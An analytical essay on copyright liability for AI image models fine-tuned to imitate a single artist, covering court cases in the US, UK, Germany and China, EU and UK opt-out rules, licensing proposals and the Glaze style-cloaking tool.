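Within days of that release, users were turning their photographs into imitations of films by Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animators behind *My Neighbor Totoro*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, used one as his profile picture. The Decoder's *OpenAI blocks artist names in image prompts but allows studio styles* found that ChatGPT refused some requests for Ghibli-style images and fulfilled others. OpenAI then said it blocked the styles of "individual living artists" but allowed "broader studio styles".

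That distinction is hard to defend on artistic grounds. Hayao Miyazaki, then 84, co-founded Studio Ghibli and did more than anyone to shape its look. Under OpenAI's rule, a user could not ask for his style by name but could ask for Ghibli's and get much the same picture. The rule makes more sense as a way to keep individual artists' names out of prompts. It does not protect the style, and copyright law generally does not either.

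OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0*, a safety document from April 2026, describes classifiers that screen the text of a request and any uploaded picture before the model generates anything, and a check on the finished image. The *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September 2026, describes a safety system built on the same foundations. Screening uploads could in principle catch users who supply an artist's picture instead of her name, but only if the classifier recognises the artist, which is much harder than matching a name against a list.

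Adobe has a broader rule for generated pictures submitted to its stock-image library. Its *Content policy for artist names, known people, fictional characters*, updated in June 2026, bans artists' names from titles, keywords and prompts, and the general rule makes no exception for dead artists. It also bans phrases such as "in the style of" and "inspired by". Adobe can check titles and keywords, but it presumably has to trust contributors about what they typed into another company's generator. A contributor who used a LoRA with an invented trigger word could follow the rule on names and still submit an imitation of one illustrator's work.

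Midjourney took the opposite approach when it promoted its list, and its users often type artists' names in prompts. Sites that host fine-tuned models have mostly focused their rules on people's faces. Civitai, one of the largest, banned models of real people in May 2025 under pressure from payment companies, but the ban does not cover a model of an illustrator's style because it does not depict her.

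Name filters mainly help artists whose names already work as prompts in a base model, such as Andersen and Rutkowski, and do little for less famous illustrators like Mengert.

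## Who is liable for a model that imitates one artist

If name filters do not protect an artist, the artist has to find someone to sue. Mengert had four possible defendants: Stability AI, which released the base model; Kalu, who fine-tuned it; Hugging Face, which hosted the result; and the users who typed the prompts.

Anyone who copies or distributes a protected work without permission can be directly liable, even if they did not know they were infringing. Someone who helped can be secondarily liable, but only if another person infringed directly. So if people use Kalu's model only to make lawful imitations, neither Hugging Face nor Stability AI can be liable for helping them.

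### Whether the model file is a copy

Most people who handle a single-artist model never handle the artist's pictures, so their liability depends on whether the model file itself counts as a copy of those pictures. If Kalu's file legally counts as a copy of Mengert's illustrations, Hugging Face was distributing copies and every download made another. If it doesn't, the only copies that matter are the ones Kalu made for training and any generated picture that is too similar to an original.

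In the main US case on this point, Sarah Andersen and other artists sued Stability AI, Midjourney and DeviantArt in January 2023 and later added Runway. Judge Orrick let the copyright claims proceed in August 2024. As JIPEL explains, the artists argue that the model is itself an infringing copy because it embodies their works in a transformed form, and that anyone who distributes the model therefore distributes the works. Orrick found both theories plausible but said they depend on whether the system contains the artists' works in some form, which he will consider again at summary judgment.

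The artists' evidence included a boast by Stability's chief executive that a two-gigabyte file held 100,000 gigabytes of pictures in compressed form and could "recreate" any one of them. Kalu gave Baio much the same figures to argue the opposite. The artists also cited research in which a model reproduced some of its training pictures when given precise prompts.

The court is not close to an answer. PayAuthors reports that Orrick has set a hearing for 29 September 2027 on summary judgment and on whether the named artists can sue on behalf of a larger class. The first expert reports are due on 8 December 2026. Orrick wrote that he did not expect to allow further delays, but he has set no trial date.

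The artists' theory is easier to apply to a small style file than to a base model. Early versions of Stable Diffusion compressed a picture of 512 by 512 pixels to about 33 kilobytes, so 32 compressed pictures take up about one megabyte, and a ten-megabyte LoRA has plenty of room for them. Fine-tuning also shows the network each picture dozens of times, and repetition makes base models reproduce particular pictures. This doesn't prove that a given LoRA stored any pictures. To test that, an expert would have to prompt the model with the training captions, with and without the LoRA, and see whether an original came back only when the LoRA was on.

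Arguing that a LoRA does nothing without its base model probably wouldn't help the person sharing the file. The US definition of a copy covers objects from which people can perceive a work "with the aid of a machine or device", and a compressed photograph also needs a program to open it.

### The UK and German rulings

The High Court in London reached a result that would suit Kalu. According to Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)*, Getty accepted that it had no evidence of training in the UK and dropped its claims about training and outputs. That left a claim for secondary infringement. In UK law, this covers people who import or deal in an "infringing copy" that they know, or have reason to believe, is one. An imported article counts as an infringing copy if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. Getty argued that the weights of Stable Diffusion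 were such an article.

On 4 November 2025 the judge in Getty's case against Stability AI accepted that an "article" can be intangible, so downloading a model could count as importing it. But she dismissed the claim because the weights had never contained Getty's photographs, even though the training had copied them. She reasoned that an article cannot qualify "if it has never consisted of/stored/contained a copy" (quoted in Adde, 2026, *Getty Images v Stability AI*). Getty had not argued that the weights stored its pictures, so the judge did not have to decide how much of a picture a file must retain.

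Under this ruling, a British site could host a LoRA that learned only Mengert's palette and brushwork. If the file stored one of her illustrations, the judge's reason for dismissing Getty's claim would not apply. The ruling also would not protect someone who trains a model at home in Leeds, because he would make his training copies in the UK, and Getty could not show that Stability had made its copies there.

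Getty's appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy" is pending. Tobitt (2025) reports in *Getty vs Stability AI ruling is 'damp squib'* that the judge who gave permission to appeal said the point had "potentially far-reaching ramifications" for AI models. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* announced the Court of Appeal hearing in 2026.

A win for Getty would affect the makers of single-artist models more than almost anyone else. A model file would then be an infringing copy if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright, regardless of what it contained. Getty would still have to prove that each importer or distributor knew or had reason to believe that the file was an infringing copy. That is hard to prove for a base model trained on billions of pictures, but it would be much easier for a file described on its page as trained on 32 illustrations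 by a living artist.

A week after the London ruling, the Munich Regional Court held that OpenAI had infringed copyright in song lyrics. The case was brought by GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for songwriters. The court found that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics, which ChatGPT returned in answer to simple requests. It also found that the memorised lyrics were copies inside the model, even though the model holds them only as numbers.

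The two courts disagree less than the results suggest. The London judge had evidence that the model held no copies, while the Munich judges found that the model in their case did. Both courts would probably treat a style file the same way, and the outcome would depend on whether its training pictures can be extracted. Lyrics make that easy to test because they can be compared word for word. With pictures, a court would have to decide whether a generated image with the same pose but a different face and a blurred background is still the original, which raises the problems of substantial similarity again.

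### The person who trains the model

Kalu is the easiest of the four to hold directly liable. He chose the 32 illustrations, copied them and said so publicly. If his copying was not fair use, he infringed, whatever the file contains.

A successful claim might not be worth much to Mengert. The owner of an American work must register the copyright before suing. JD Supra's *Andersen v. Stability AI* reports that Kelly McKernan and Karla Ortiz, two of the three artists who started the case, had registered nothing and had to concede their copyright claims. The judge limited the third artist, Andersen, to the works she had registered.

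Registration also affects how much an owner can recover. An owner who registered before the infringement began can generally ask for statutory damages of $750 to $30,000 for each work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful, without proving a loss. If all 32 illustrations qualified as separate works, the ordinary range would be $24,000 to $960,000, for a model that cost less than two dollars to train. An owner who registered too late has to prove her loss or the infringer's profit. Kalu gave the model away, so he made no obvious profit, and the loss from the training copies may be no more than an unpaid licence fee. In either case, the artist's clients would get the money for the pictures they own.

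The place of training matters too, because US copyright law generally does not cover copying that happens entirely abroad. Kalu lived in Canada and rented a graphics processor, which could have been anywhere. An artist may have to sue to find out which country's law covers the training. Releasing the file to Americans is a separate act, but it infringes only if the file is a copy.

A court could order someone like Kalu to take his model down. It would have much more trouble reaching the people who had already downloaded it, some of whom may have built other models from it.

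### Hosting sites in China

Chinese courts have come closest to deciding whether a site is liable for hosting a model that imitates one artist. In two of their cases, users trained LoRAs on one character and shared them on the platform where they trained them.

The first character was Ultraman, the hero of a long-running Japanese science fiction franchise. Users uploaded pictures of him, trained LoRAs on them and published the files, which other users could combine with a base model. The owner sued the platform for 300,000 yuan. In September 2024 the Hangzhou Internet Court ordered it to pay 30,000 yuan, about $4,200, and to delete the infringing images and LoRAs. Hogan Lovells reports that the owner appealed because it also wanted a finding of unfair competition, and that the appeal court upheld the judgment on 30 December 2024.

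The Hangzhou court held that the platform should have known what its users were doing and took too little care to prevent it. The court did not find that the platform had copied anything itself. According to China IP Law Update's *Hangzhou Internet Court*, the judges said a platform does not necessarily have to check users' uploads in advance. But this one had displayed Ultraman images and models on its homepage, charged membership fees, rewarded users for publishing models, and stated in its terms of service that it would not review what they published.

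The court also relied on how LoRAs work. An ordinary image generator's results vary so much that its operator can hardly predict or control them, but an Ultraman LoRA reliably produces the same character, and anyone on the site can reuse it. The judges concluded that the platform should have foreseen the infringement. This is the nearest any of these courts has come to accepting that fine-tuned models deserve different treatment from base models. The court's reasoning rested on the LoRA's predictable output, not on how much of the training set belonged to one owner.

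The second case concerned Medusa, a character in the animated series *Battle Through the Heavens*. A user took more than twenty screenshots of her, trained a LoRA on them with a platform's built-in tool and published it for others to use. On 3 November 2025 a district court in Shanghai held the user liable but not the platform. The user had to pay the copyright owner 30,000 yuan for its losses and 20,000 for its legal costs, a total of about $7,000, according to press reports collected in the OECD's *Shanghai Court Rules User Liable for AI-Generated Copyright Infringement*. The court found that the user had a commercial purpose and had reproduced Medusa's original features in training, publishing and using the model.

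The Shanghai platform had a complaints system and checked models automatically before publication. When it was sued, it promptly removed every Medusa model and added keywords to its filter. The court found no obvious fault. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Intellectual Property 2026*, add that the platform's user agreement had clauses on intellectual property. They read the two cases as consistent, with a platform liable only if it knew or should have known about the infringement and failed to act in time.

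That only partly explains the results. The Hangzhou platform also blocked content after it was sued, but the court treated this as proof that it could have acted sooner. The Shanghai platform's automatic check had let the Medusa model through, and the site had a section for anime. The clearest difference is that the Hangzhou platform had put the infringing character on its homepage while disclaiming any responsibility for reviewing uploads. The Shanghai judgment was not public when Li and colleagues wrote, so other facts may have mattered.

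Both cases are weaker precedents for Mengert than they look, because Ultraman and Medusa are characters. Copyright protects each character's fixed face, body and costume, so a file that reliably draws the character reliably infringes. A court could not find the same kind of infringement in a file that reliably produces soft brushwork and warm colours, unless that combination counts as protected expression. A moderator can also recognise Ultraman at a glance, but few would recognise an illustrator's style unless the uploader had put her name on the file.

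Mengert's clients are in a better position than she is, because they could rely on the reasoning in both cases if the model draws one of their characters on request.

### Cox v. Sony

American law no longer seems to accept the Hangzhou court's standard. For decades, appeals courts held people liable for contributory infringement if they knew about someone else's infringement and materially contributed to it. Ochoa (2026), in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, says the Supreme Court seems to have rejected that rule on 25 March 2026.

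The case, Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment, began when record companies sued an internet provider over subscribers who shared music illegally. Cox had received more than 163,000 infringement notices and cut off only a handful of customers, and a jury awarded the record companies $1 billion. All nine justices agreed that Cox was not liable. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for seven of them, held that a provider is contributorily liable only if it intended people to use its service to infringe, so continuing to provide the service while knowing about the infringement is not enough. Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers' Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement* quotes the two ways to prove intent. The provider must have "affirmatively induc[ed] the infringement" or "sold a service tailored to infringement".

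Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed with the result in the Cox music piracy case but wrote that the majority "needlessly curtails secondary liability" (Axios, *SCOTUS sides with Cox in landmark music piracy case*, 2026).

The New York Times dropped its contributory infringement claim against OpenAI in June, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *New York Times abandons contributory infringement claim v. OpenAI* (2026). In August the judge permanently dismissed the news publishers' contributory infringement claims against OpenAI.

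Lower courts have since had to decide what still counts as intent. Frankfurt Kurnit's *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox* (2026) describes two rulings relevant to sites that host LoRAs. In Nazemian v. NVIDIA, authors alleged that NVIDIA gave customers scripts for downloading The Pile, a dataset that contained pirated books. NVIDIA answered that its toolkit as a whole had many lawful uses. In May 2026, the judge looked only at the scripts, found it plausible that they had no lawful use, and let the claim continue.

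The owner of a character could make the same argument against a host. Hugging Face hosts a huge number of lawful files, but the owner would argue that the one file made to draw Ultraman has little other use. This argument is weak against a style LoRA. If imitating Mengert's style is usually lawful, a file that imitates it has many lawful uses, and an occasional near-copy would not make it a tool for infringement.

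In Grecco v. Twitter, decided six days after Cox, a photographer said Twitter had ignored all of the more than 100 takedown notices he sent. The judge let his case proceed, noting that Cox had at least tried to discourage its customers from infringing. An artist who finds a LoRA of her work could therefore notify the host. US law gives hosts a reason to respond, because those that promptly remove infringing material after a proper notice can usually avoid damages. But the notice must identify a work she owns and the material that infringes it. If the uploader posted her training pictures beside the file, she can point to those. If he posted only the LoRA, she has to argue that the file itself is a copy, a question Orrick has put off until 2027.

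Neither judge decided whether the allegations were true, and it is unclear whether either ruling would hold up after a trial or on appeal.

Cox also did not abolish vicarious liability, which applies to someone who can control an infringer and profits directly from the infringement. It could apply more easily to a company like fal, which charges for each training run and does the work on its own servers, than to a site that stores files for free. fal could reply that customers pay for the computing whether or not they own the pictures.

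The Ultraman platform might still lose in the United States, but the copyright owner would have to show that it encouraged infringement, rather than that it should have known about it. The owner could point to the platform featuring Ultraman on its homepage and rewarding people who published models, which seems a reasonable argument. A site that listed the same files in a search index without promoting them would probably win.

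### The maker of the base model

Companies that train base models face direct claims over their own copying, and Cox does not affect those claims. Getty's US suit against Stability AI shows that a plaintiff can argue much more there than Getty could in London. The copyright claims were among those that survived an April ruling, according to AI Law Wiki's *News Getty Images Stability AI Ruling 2026* (2026), so Getty can now seek evidence about Stability's training data.

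It would be harder to hold the base model's maker liable for what other people did with it. Stability released Stable Diffusion for anyone to adapt, and Kalu could not have imitated Mengert without it. Under the old rule, an artist might have argued that Stability knew people would fine-tune the model on living artists and gave them the means to do it. Now she would have to prove that Stability encouraged them to infringe or built the model for that purpose. Stable Diffusion is clearly not tailored to copying one illustrator, since it can also draw a bicycle, a fox or a living room.

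Cox does less damage to another of the Andersen plaintiffs' arguments against Stability. They say the company induced infringement by giving other AI providers a model that already contains the artists' works, which those providers would be copying. This argument depends on the model theory. The plaintiffs may also have to plead it as contributory infringement rather than as a separate inducement claim. After Cox, a court dismissed a separate inducement claim in a suit that Eminem's former publisher brought against Meta, holding that inducement is only one way of proving contributory infringement, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Eight Mile Style, LLC et al. v. Meta Platforms, Inc. et al* (2026).

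The sharpest dispute over Cox involves Midjourney, which makes its model and runs it for customers. Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. sued in 2025 because the service generates pictures of characters such as Darth Vader, Bugs Bunny and Superman. In July 2026 Midjourney asked Judge John Kronstadt for judgment on the contributory claim. It argued that an online service is not liable just because some users use it to infringe, and that the studios had not alleged that it actively encouraged infringement, according to MLex's *Midjourney moves for judgment against Disney, Warner's US copyright claims* (2026).

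The studios replied that Midjourney had misread Cox, which still allows claims that a company intentionally promoted infringement, according to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Disney v. Midjourney* describes this as an attempt to save the claim, since the part based on knowledge and material contribution is hard to defend after Cox. Kronstadt had not ruled by mid-October. Even if Midjourney wins the motion, the studios keep their direct infringement claims, and Midjourney's main defence to those is fair use.

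Another judge in the same federal district has already allowed similar claims to proceed. The three studios also sued MiniMax, the Chinese company behind the Hailuo AI video generator. The defense relied on Cox, but in May 2026 Judge Stanley Blumenfeld found that the studios had plausibly alleged "widespread, intentional acts of direct and secondary infringement", as quoted by MLex (2026). The studios had strong allegations that MiniMax encouraged infringement. According to the law firm Offit Kurman, MiniMax's promotional material featured clips of the studios' characters, and it sponsored tutorials on making videos such as Spider-Man kissing Supergirl.

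Artists could point to comparable conduct by Midjourney, whose chief executive publicised a list of thousands of artists whose styles the product could imitate. But telling customers to type Karla Ortiz's name invites them to imitate her style, which most courts would allow, rather than to copy a protected character such as Spider-Man. Unless the artists can show that typing the names often yields pictures substantially similar to particular works, the promotion will help their false endorsement claim more than their copyright claim.

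The Midjourney case also shows how much work it takes to prove what a base model was trained on. Midjourney chose in November 2025 to answer the studios' questions by producing its training data, but a magistrate judge did not approve the method until 29 September 2026, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol under which Midjourney must copy all image* (2026). Midjourney must copy all the image and video data behind versions 4 to 8 of its image model and behind its video model into cloud storage that the studios' side controls, and a named person must swear that nothing is missing. Three film studios can share the cost of storing and searching that data. An illustrator suing alone would have no one to share it with, though someone suing Kalu would need to look at only 32 pictures.

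### The person who types the prompt

None of these cases includes a claim against somebody who only typed prompts. The Shanghai user lost because he had also trained and published the model.

A person who generates a picture substantially similar to one of Mengert's illustrations has probably made an infringing copy, even if they didn't mean to copy her and had never heard of her. Posting or selling the picture adds to their liability. Suppose a book designer picks a LoRA from an online menu because she likes the sample images, not knowing that its maker trained it on one illustrator and gave it an invented trigger word. If she turns the strength up and the output reproduces the pose and setting of a training picture, her publisher may print a near-copy of a picture that nobody in the office has ever seen. She could argue that she created her picture independently, but the model she used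 was trained on the original.

Publishers are also the users an artist is most likely to find and those most able to pay. A hobbyist who keeps his pictures on his own computer will almost never face a legal claim.

A company that runs the model may itself be making the copy. Stability has argued in the EVOX case that users generate the images, but courts elsewhere have been less willing to accept that argument. The Munich court held OpenAI, not its users, responsible for the lyrics because simple requests had produced them. According to Li and colleagues, in an earlier Ultraman case in February 2024, the Guangzhou Internet Court held a platform directly liable because its own system had generated the character in response to users' prompts. It ordered the platform to pay 10,000 yuan. Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* reports that an adviser to the EU's top court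 thinks Google may be responsible when its Gemini model gives infringing answers, though that case concerns news articles.

These rulings would help an artist most against services that accept a reference picture or offer finished style LoRAs on their own servers. They would not help against someone who downloads a LoRA and runs it at home, since no company takes part in making the picture. The artist could sue only that user over the output, and she would have to show that a particular picture he made copies a particular one of hers.

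## Opt-outs, consent and technical protection

Suing over each picture is slow and expensive, so many artists would rather prevent the copying. Of the ways to do this, lawmakers have developed the opt-out furthest. It is a notice from a rightsholder that nobody may use a work for AI training. Lawmakers designed it for companies that collect billions of pictures, and it works much less well against someone who collects 32.

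### How the European opt-out works

In the European Union, people may copy works for AI training unless the owner objects. Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for text and data mining and keep the copies for as long as the mining requires. The directive defines mining as "any automated analytical technique aimed at analysing text and data in digital form" to produce information such as patterns and correlations (quoted in Szpunar, 2026, *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*). Article 4 covers commercial mining as well as research, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The New Copyright Directive*.

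The exception does not apply to a work whose owner has "expressly reserved" that use in an appropriate manner. For work that is online, this usually means a notice that a machine can read. The process has four steps:

1. The copyright owner decides to reserve the right. Mengert could do this for pictures she owns, but only Disney could do it for Disney's.
2. The owner publishes the notice. The most common form is robots.txt, a text file on a website that lists the pages automated programs should leave alone.
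3. The developer's crawler, the program that collects pictures from the web, reads the notice and skips the work.
4. A developer who still wants the work asks the owner for a licence.

An illustrator can control robots.txt on her own website, but not on Instagram, her publisher's site or a fan's page, and a notice on her site doesn't cover copies elsewhere. She could instead attach the notice to the image file as metadata, information stored with the picture. *Copyright & AI* (2026), an article on a blog run by the technology industry group CCIA, objects that websites routinely strip metadata and that metadata cannot reliably show who owns a work. CCIA's members would benefit from a narrow opt-out, but the objection is sound, since even a screenshot leaves the metadata behind.

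The European Commission has been trying to get agreement on which opt-out notices developers must respect. *AI Opt-Out protocols Where Are We?*, by the picture agency trade body CEPIC, reports that the consultation assessed seven methods and found strong disagreement. After a workshop in June 2026 ended without agreement, the Commission delayed the next one. On 19 October, Creative Commons' *Key Issues* (2026) still described a system with no agreed standard, in which developers did not respect even robots.txt. The Commission will publish a list of accepted methods once the parties agree, and review it at least every two years, according to SCL's *European Commission consults on protocols for reserving rights*.

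A central registry might solve the problem of stray copies. According to Pinsent Masons' *AI opt-out registry for content creators backed in new study*, a study for the Commission described the current tools as "frequently fragmented, unevenly implemented and, in many cases, insufficiently effective in practice" and recommended a registry of digital fingerprints. A fingerprint is a code computed from the picture, so it stays the same when someone renames the file or converts it to another format. A developer could check every picture it downloads against the registry, wherever it found the copy. But the registry would not decide who owns a work, and a fingerprint cannot identify an artist's style.

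Opt-out rules arguably also conflict with the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty. Bersh (2024), in *An Exceptional Formality Under Berne*, argues that the treaty protects works automatically and forbids countries to make that protection depend on paperwork. Having to file a notice to keep control over copying is arguably paperwork of this kind. Defenders can answer that the artist keeps her copyright either way and that the notice only switches off one exception to it, but this is less convincing if the exception covers most of the copying that worries her.

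An opt-out probably has no effect on models that are already trained. If the exception applied when a developer copied the picture, a later notice does not make that copying unlawful, and Article 4 does not require anyone to retrain a model. Removing one artist from a finished model is also difficult. Ren and colleagues note that methods for erasing particular concepts from a model's weights often work poorly when there are many to erase, and that other researchers have recovered erased concepts.

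### The AI Act and its enforcement

The EU's AI Act makes respecting opt-outs a duty that a regulator can enforce. Companies that place general-purpose models on the EU market must have a policy for finding and respecting opt-outs and must publish a summary of their training data, according to the European Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026). Companies that sign a voluntary code of practice also promise to use crawlers that obey robots.txt. The Commission's AI Office supervises companies whether or not they sign.

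These duties began in August 2025, and the AI Office gained its enforcement powers a year later. The Commission can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Enforcement starts in August 2027 for models that were already on the market when the duties began, according to Hill's *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The older base models that people have fine-tuned for years therefore have the longest grace period.

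Most illustrators will learn little from the training summaries required by the EU AI Act. A company has to list the top 10 percent of the web domains it scraped, and a small company only the top 5 percent or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower. An illustrator's own site is unlikely to be listed. A big gallery site might be, but that would not show whose pictures the company took. The Commission recommends that companies answer rightsholders' questions about particular domains, but does not require it. The Act also gives an artist no claim for damages, so she would still have to sue for copyright infringement in a national court.

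The EU's top court has not yet ruled on whether the mining exception covers generative AI. The question reached it in a Hungarian news publisher's case against Google. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the court, gave his opinion on 3 November 2026. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), he considered the training questions hypothetical because there was no evidence that Google had trained on the publisher's articles. He answered them anyway, and thought the exception generally allows the training of language models. His opinion does not bind the judges, and he warned that some of his views on the hypothetical questions were provisional.

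If the court agrees with him and extends the reasoning to images, an artist in the EU who has not filed a notice will have almost no claim over base-model training. The unsettled details of how to file one would then matter a great deal.

### The UK's abandoned proposal

The UK considered the same approach and dropped it. Its existing mining exception covers only non-commercial research, so a company that copies pictures in the UK to train a commercial model generally needs permission. In December 2024 the government proposed a broad exception with an opt-out. According to the UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), most of the 11,520 responses rejected it. People in the creative industries thought opting out would be impractical, while some AI developers and researchers thought the proposal was stricter than other countries' rules. Computer Weekly's *UK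 government puts brakes on opt-out copyright exemption for AI* (2026) puts support at 3 percent. That figure is a poor measure of public opinion because most responses reflected the views of rightsholders and many were based on template letters.

The March 2026 report said that the government no longer preferred an exception with an opt-out, and would not change the law until it was confident that reform would work. In August the government gave the same answer to Edward Phelan's petition *Protect creators' rights*, which asks for a law requiring developers to disclose the copyrighted works they train on. It also said it was reviewing the tools that creators have for controlling their work online. By 13 October the chair of the committee that covers the creative industries had asked the minister, in the House of Commons letter *AI and copyright* (2026), which department was now responsible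 and when the review would appear.

For now, an artist in the UK does not have to file anything to keep her rights, and anyone who fine-tunes a model on her pictures in the UK needs her permission or a defence. The law is harder to enforce against large developers because they can train in countries with looser rules, as the government acknowledges in its report.

### Voluntary registries

The United States has no statutory opt-out, and an owner's objection does not by itself defeat a fair use defence. Artists there have relied on schemes that companies join by choice. The best known came from the start-up Spawning, which in 2022 opened *Have I Been Trained?*, a website where people could search the LAION collections for their pictures and mark them as off limits. That December, Stability AI agreed to leave marked pictures out of the training data for Stable Diffusion 3.

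By March 2023 Spawning had counted 80 million opted-out pictures, equal to about 1.4 percent of LAION's 5.85 billion. It later put the total above 1.5 billion. Neither figure measures how many artists took part, because platforms such as ArtStation and Shutterstock registered pictures in bulk. Stability's promise to honor opt-outs covered only its next model. Stability did not retrain the earlier versions, which people had already downloaded and were fine-tuning.

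An opt-out may not protect an artist from name prompting, even if the developer honors it. Suppose a painter has 1,000 captioned pictures in the training data, and a model needs about 300 to imitate her when prompted with her name, a figure within the range Verma and colleagues estimated. The opt-out would have to remove more than 700 of the pictures, including copies on sites she doesn't know about. An opt-out would change little for an illustrator already below that threshold.

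### Fine-tuning after an opt-out

Opting out of a base model's training data would not prevent fine-tuning, even if the developer honoured every request. Even Blank Canvas Diffusion could learn a painter's style, so someone with a folder of Mengert's illustrations could add hers to such a model.

In EU law, an opt-out probably binds people who fine-tune a model as well as the developer of the base model. The exception in Article 4 applies to any kind of user and sets no minimum number of works, so a hobbyist in Lyon who fine-tunes a model on 32 pictures could try to rely on it. But the exception does not cover works whose owner has validly reserved her rights, so copying them would infringe unless another exception applies. Some EU countries allow copying for private, non-commercial use, which might protect him while he keeps the model to himself, but probably not if he publishes it as Kalu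 did.

Even when the artist has filed no opt-out notice, the EU mining exception may not cover someone who fine-tunes a model on her pictures. Fine-tuning extracts patterns and uses the same loss as ordinary training, but EU copyright exceptions must also satisfy a three-part test. They may apply only in special cases, must not conflict with the normal exploitation of the work, and must not unreasonably harm the owner's legitimate interests. Szpunar thought that the mining exception passes this test for language models in general. A court could easily reach a different result for a model trained on one illustrator's pictures to produce the kind of pictures she sells. Japan's guidance already treats additional training on one creator's works as a separate problem.

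So the law may well be on the artist's side, but nobody is in a position to apply it. The hobbyist saves pictures by hand and never opens robots.txt. The AI Act does not help, because the Commission's guidelines generally treat someone who modifies a model as its provider only if they used more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. Ren and colleagues cite a figure of about 200,000 hours on a data-centre graphics processor for Stable Diffusion 1.4. A third of that is about 67,000 hours, while Kalu's training took two and a half hours.

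### Asking first and paying

The main alternative to opt-outs is opt-in, where a developer needs the owner's permission before training. Many artists seem to want this more than an end to AI images. Shawn Shan and other researchers at the University of Chicago surveyed more than a thousand people, mostly professional artists, for *Glaze* (2023). Participants were often more concerned about companies taking their work without permission or payment than about AI art existing. One wrote that if artists were asked and paid, "I would have no problem".

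*The Battle for Data* (Biga, 2026), a policy paper funded by Meta, defends the opt-out against this alternative. Biga argues that developers cannot license every item, and that creators remain protected because copyright still applies to whatever the model generates. Both points are reasonable for a base model, but neither applies well to a single-artist model. A fine-tuner needs only one licence or a handful, and because most of the model's images probably don't infringe, protection against infringing outputs gives the artist little in return for losing control over the training copies.

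Like an opt-out, an opt-in rule would not stop a hobbyist from training a model at home. It would make the hobbyist's position clearer, because they could no longer say they had seen no notice.

Others would allow the training and pay creators for it. In March 2026 the European Parliament called for fair remuneration, and the Commission has said it will look at measures to make licensing easier. Creative Commons proposes a levy that would support open information in general but give individual creators no right to payment.

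A scheme that paid individuals would need a rule for dividing the money, and no attribution method can yet measure how much each person's work contributed to an image. The simplest rule is an equal payment per picture. If developers paid €100 million for a training set of 600 million pictures, each picture would earn about 17 cents. Mengert's 32 pictures would earn about €5.33, some of which would go to her clients.

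Charging for fine-tuning would direct the money much better. A company like fal already bills customers for each training run, so it could add a royalty for the artist whose pictures the customer uploads. The proposed EU registry could help the company identify that artist. Checking 30 uploaded pictures against a list of fingerprints is far less work than checking billions, and the company could refuse the run if the owner had opted out. The study did not propose the registry for this purpose, and the scheme would miss anyone who trains a model on their own computer.

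### Blocking names and removing models

When an image service refuses prompts that name living artists, the artists don't have to do anything, but the refusal has no effect on a fine-tuned model that someone runs at home. Artists can address fine-tuning more directly by asking the website that hosts a model to take it down. Hugging Face accepts copyright notices under the US procedure. Civitai has included an option in its report form for artists who believe a model uses their art, and its staff review the complaint but don't promise to remove the model. This option goes further than US law requires, because artists can object to the training without pointing to an infringing picture.

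A site could adopt a simpler rule and remove any model whose page names a living artist who objects. Moderators could apply it without judging whether two pictures are similar, and it would help illustrators whose clients own the copyright in their work. But an uploader could avoid the rule by leaving out the artist's name, which would also make the model harder for the artist to find. Requiring uploaders to say where their training pictures came from would help identify some of these models, though some uploaders would lie.

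The site would also have to guard against false complaints, perhaps by asking for proof of identity. Anyone who had already downloaded the model could upload it elsewhere under another title.

### Altering pictures before posting them

Artists can also alter their pictures before posting them. The program Glaze adds faint changes, called a style cloak, to a picture. Shan and colleagues developed it with professional artists, including Karla Ortiz.

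Glaze exploits the difference between what a person sees in a picture and the features, or list of numbers, that a model extracts from it. Glaze first makes a copy of the artwork in a very different style. It then searches for small changes to the original that bring its features close to those of the restyled copy. In symbols, it looks for the change δ that gives the smallest value of

‖Φ(x + δ) − Φ(y)‖²

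while keeping the visible difference between x and x + δ below a set limit. Here x is the artwork, y is the restyled copy and Φ is the part of the model that computes the features. A viewer still sees the artist's drawing with, at most, a slight texture. A model fine-tuned on a set of such pictures learns to connect the artist with the wrong style, and its images come out looking like someone else's.

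The researchers tested Glaze mainly by surveying artists. They first showed participants imitations made from unprotected pictures by 23 artists. Seventy-seven percent thought the model had imitated the artists successfully or very successfully, and another 19 percent thought it had been somewhat successful. With Glaze, 93 percent rated the protection as successful, and 92 percent thought the changes to the pictures were too small to harm the art's value.

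Many artists already have years of unprotected work online, so the researchers also tested sets in which only a quarter of the pictures were cloaked. For these sets, 87.2 percent of the artists still rated the protection as successful. The figure stayed above 85 percent in tests where the researchers tried to defeat the cloak.

These ratings probably overstate how much income Glaze could protect. The artists who gave them, like the New York illustrators, notice flaws a client might miss, so an imitation they reject could still cost someone a commission. The researchers recruited participants through artists' networks, where opposition to AI imitation is strong. The tests also used the image models of early 2023, and protection designed around one model's features may work less well on a newer one.

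Later research found that Glaze and similar tools are unreliable against determined imitators. They may still deter a casual imitator who gives up when the results look wrong. But an artist cannot recall unprotected copies already online, and she cannot make her clients use the altered version when they publish her work.

Artists can be sure that nobody will train on a picture only if they never show it to anyone. More than 95 percent of the artists in the survey posted work online. Of those, 53 percent had already reduced or removed it, or expected to, and 55 percent of that group thought this would significantly harm their careers.
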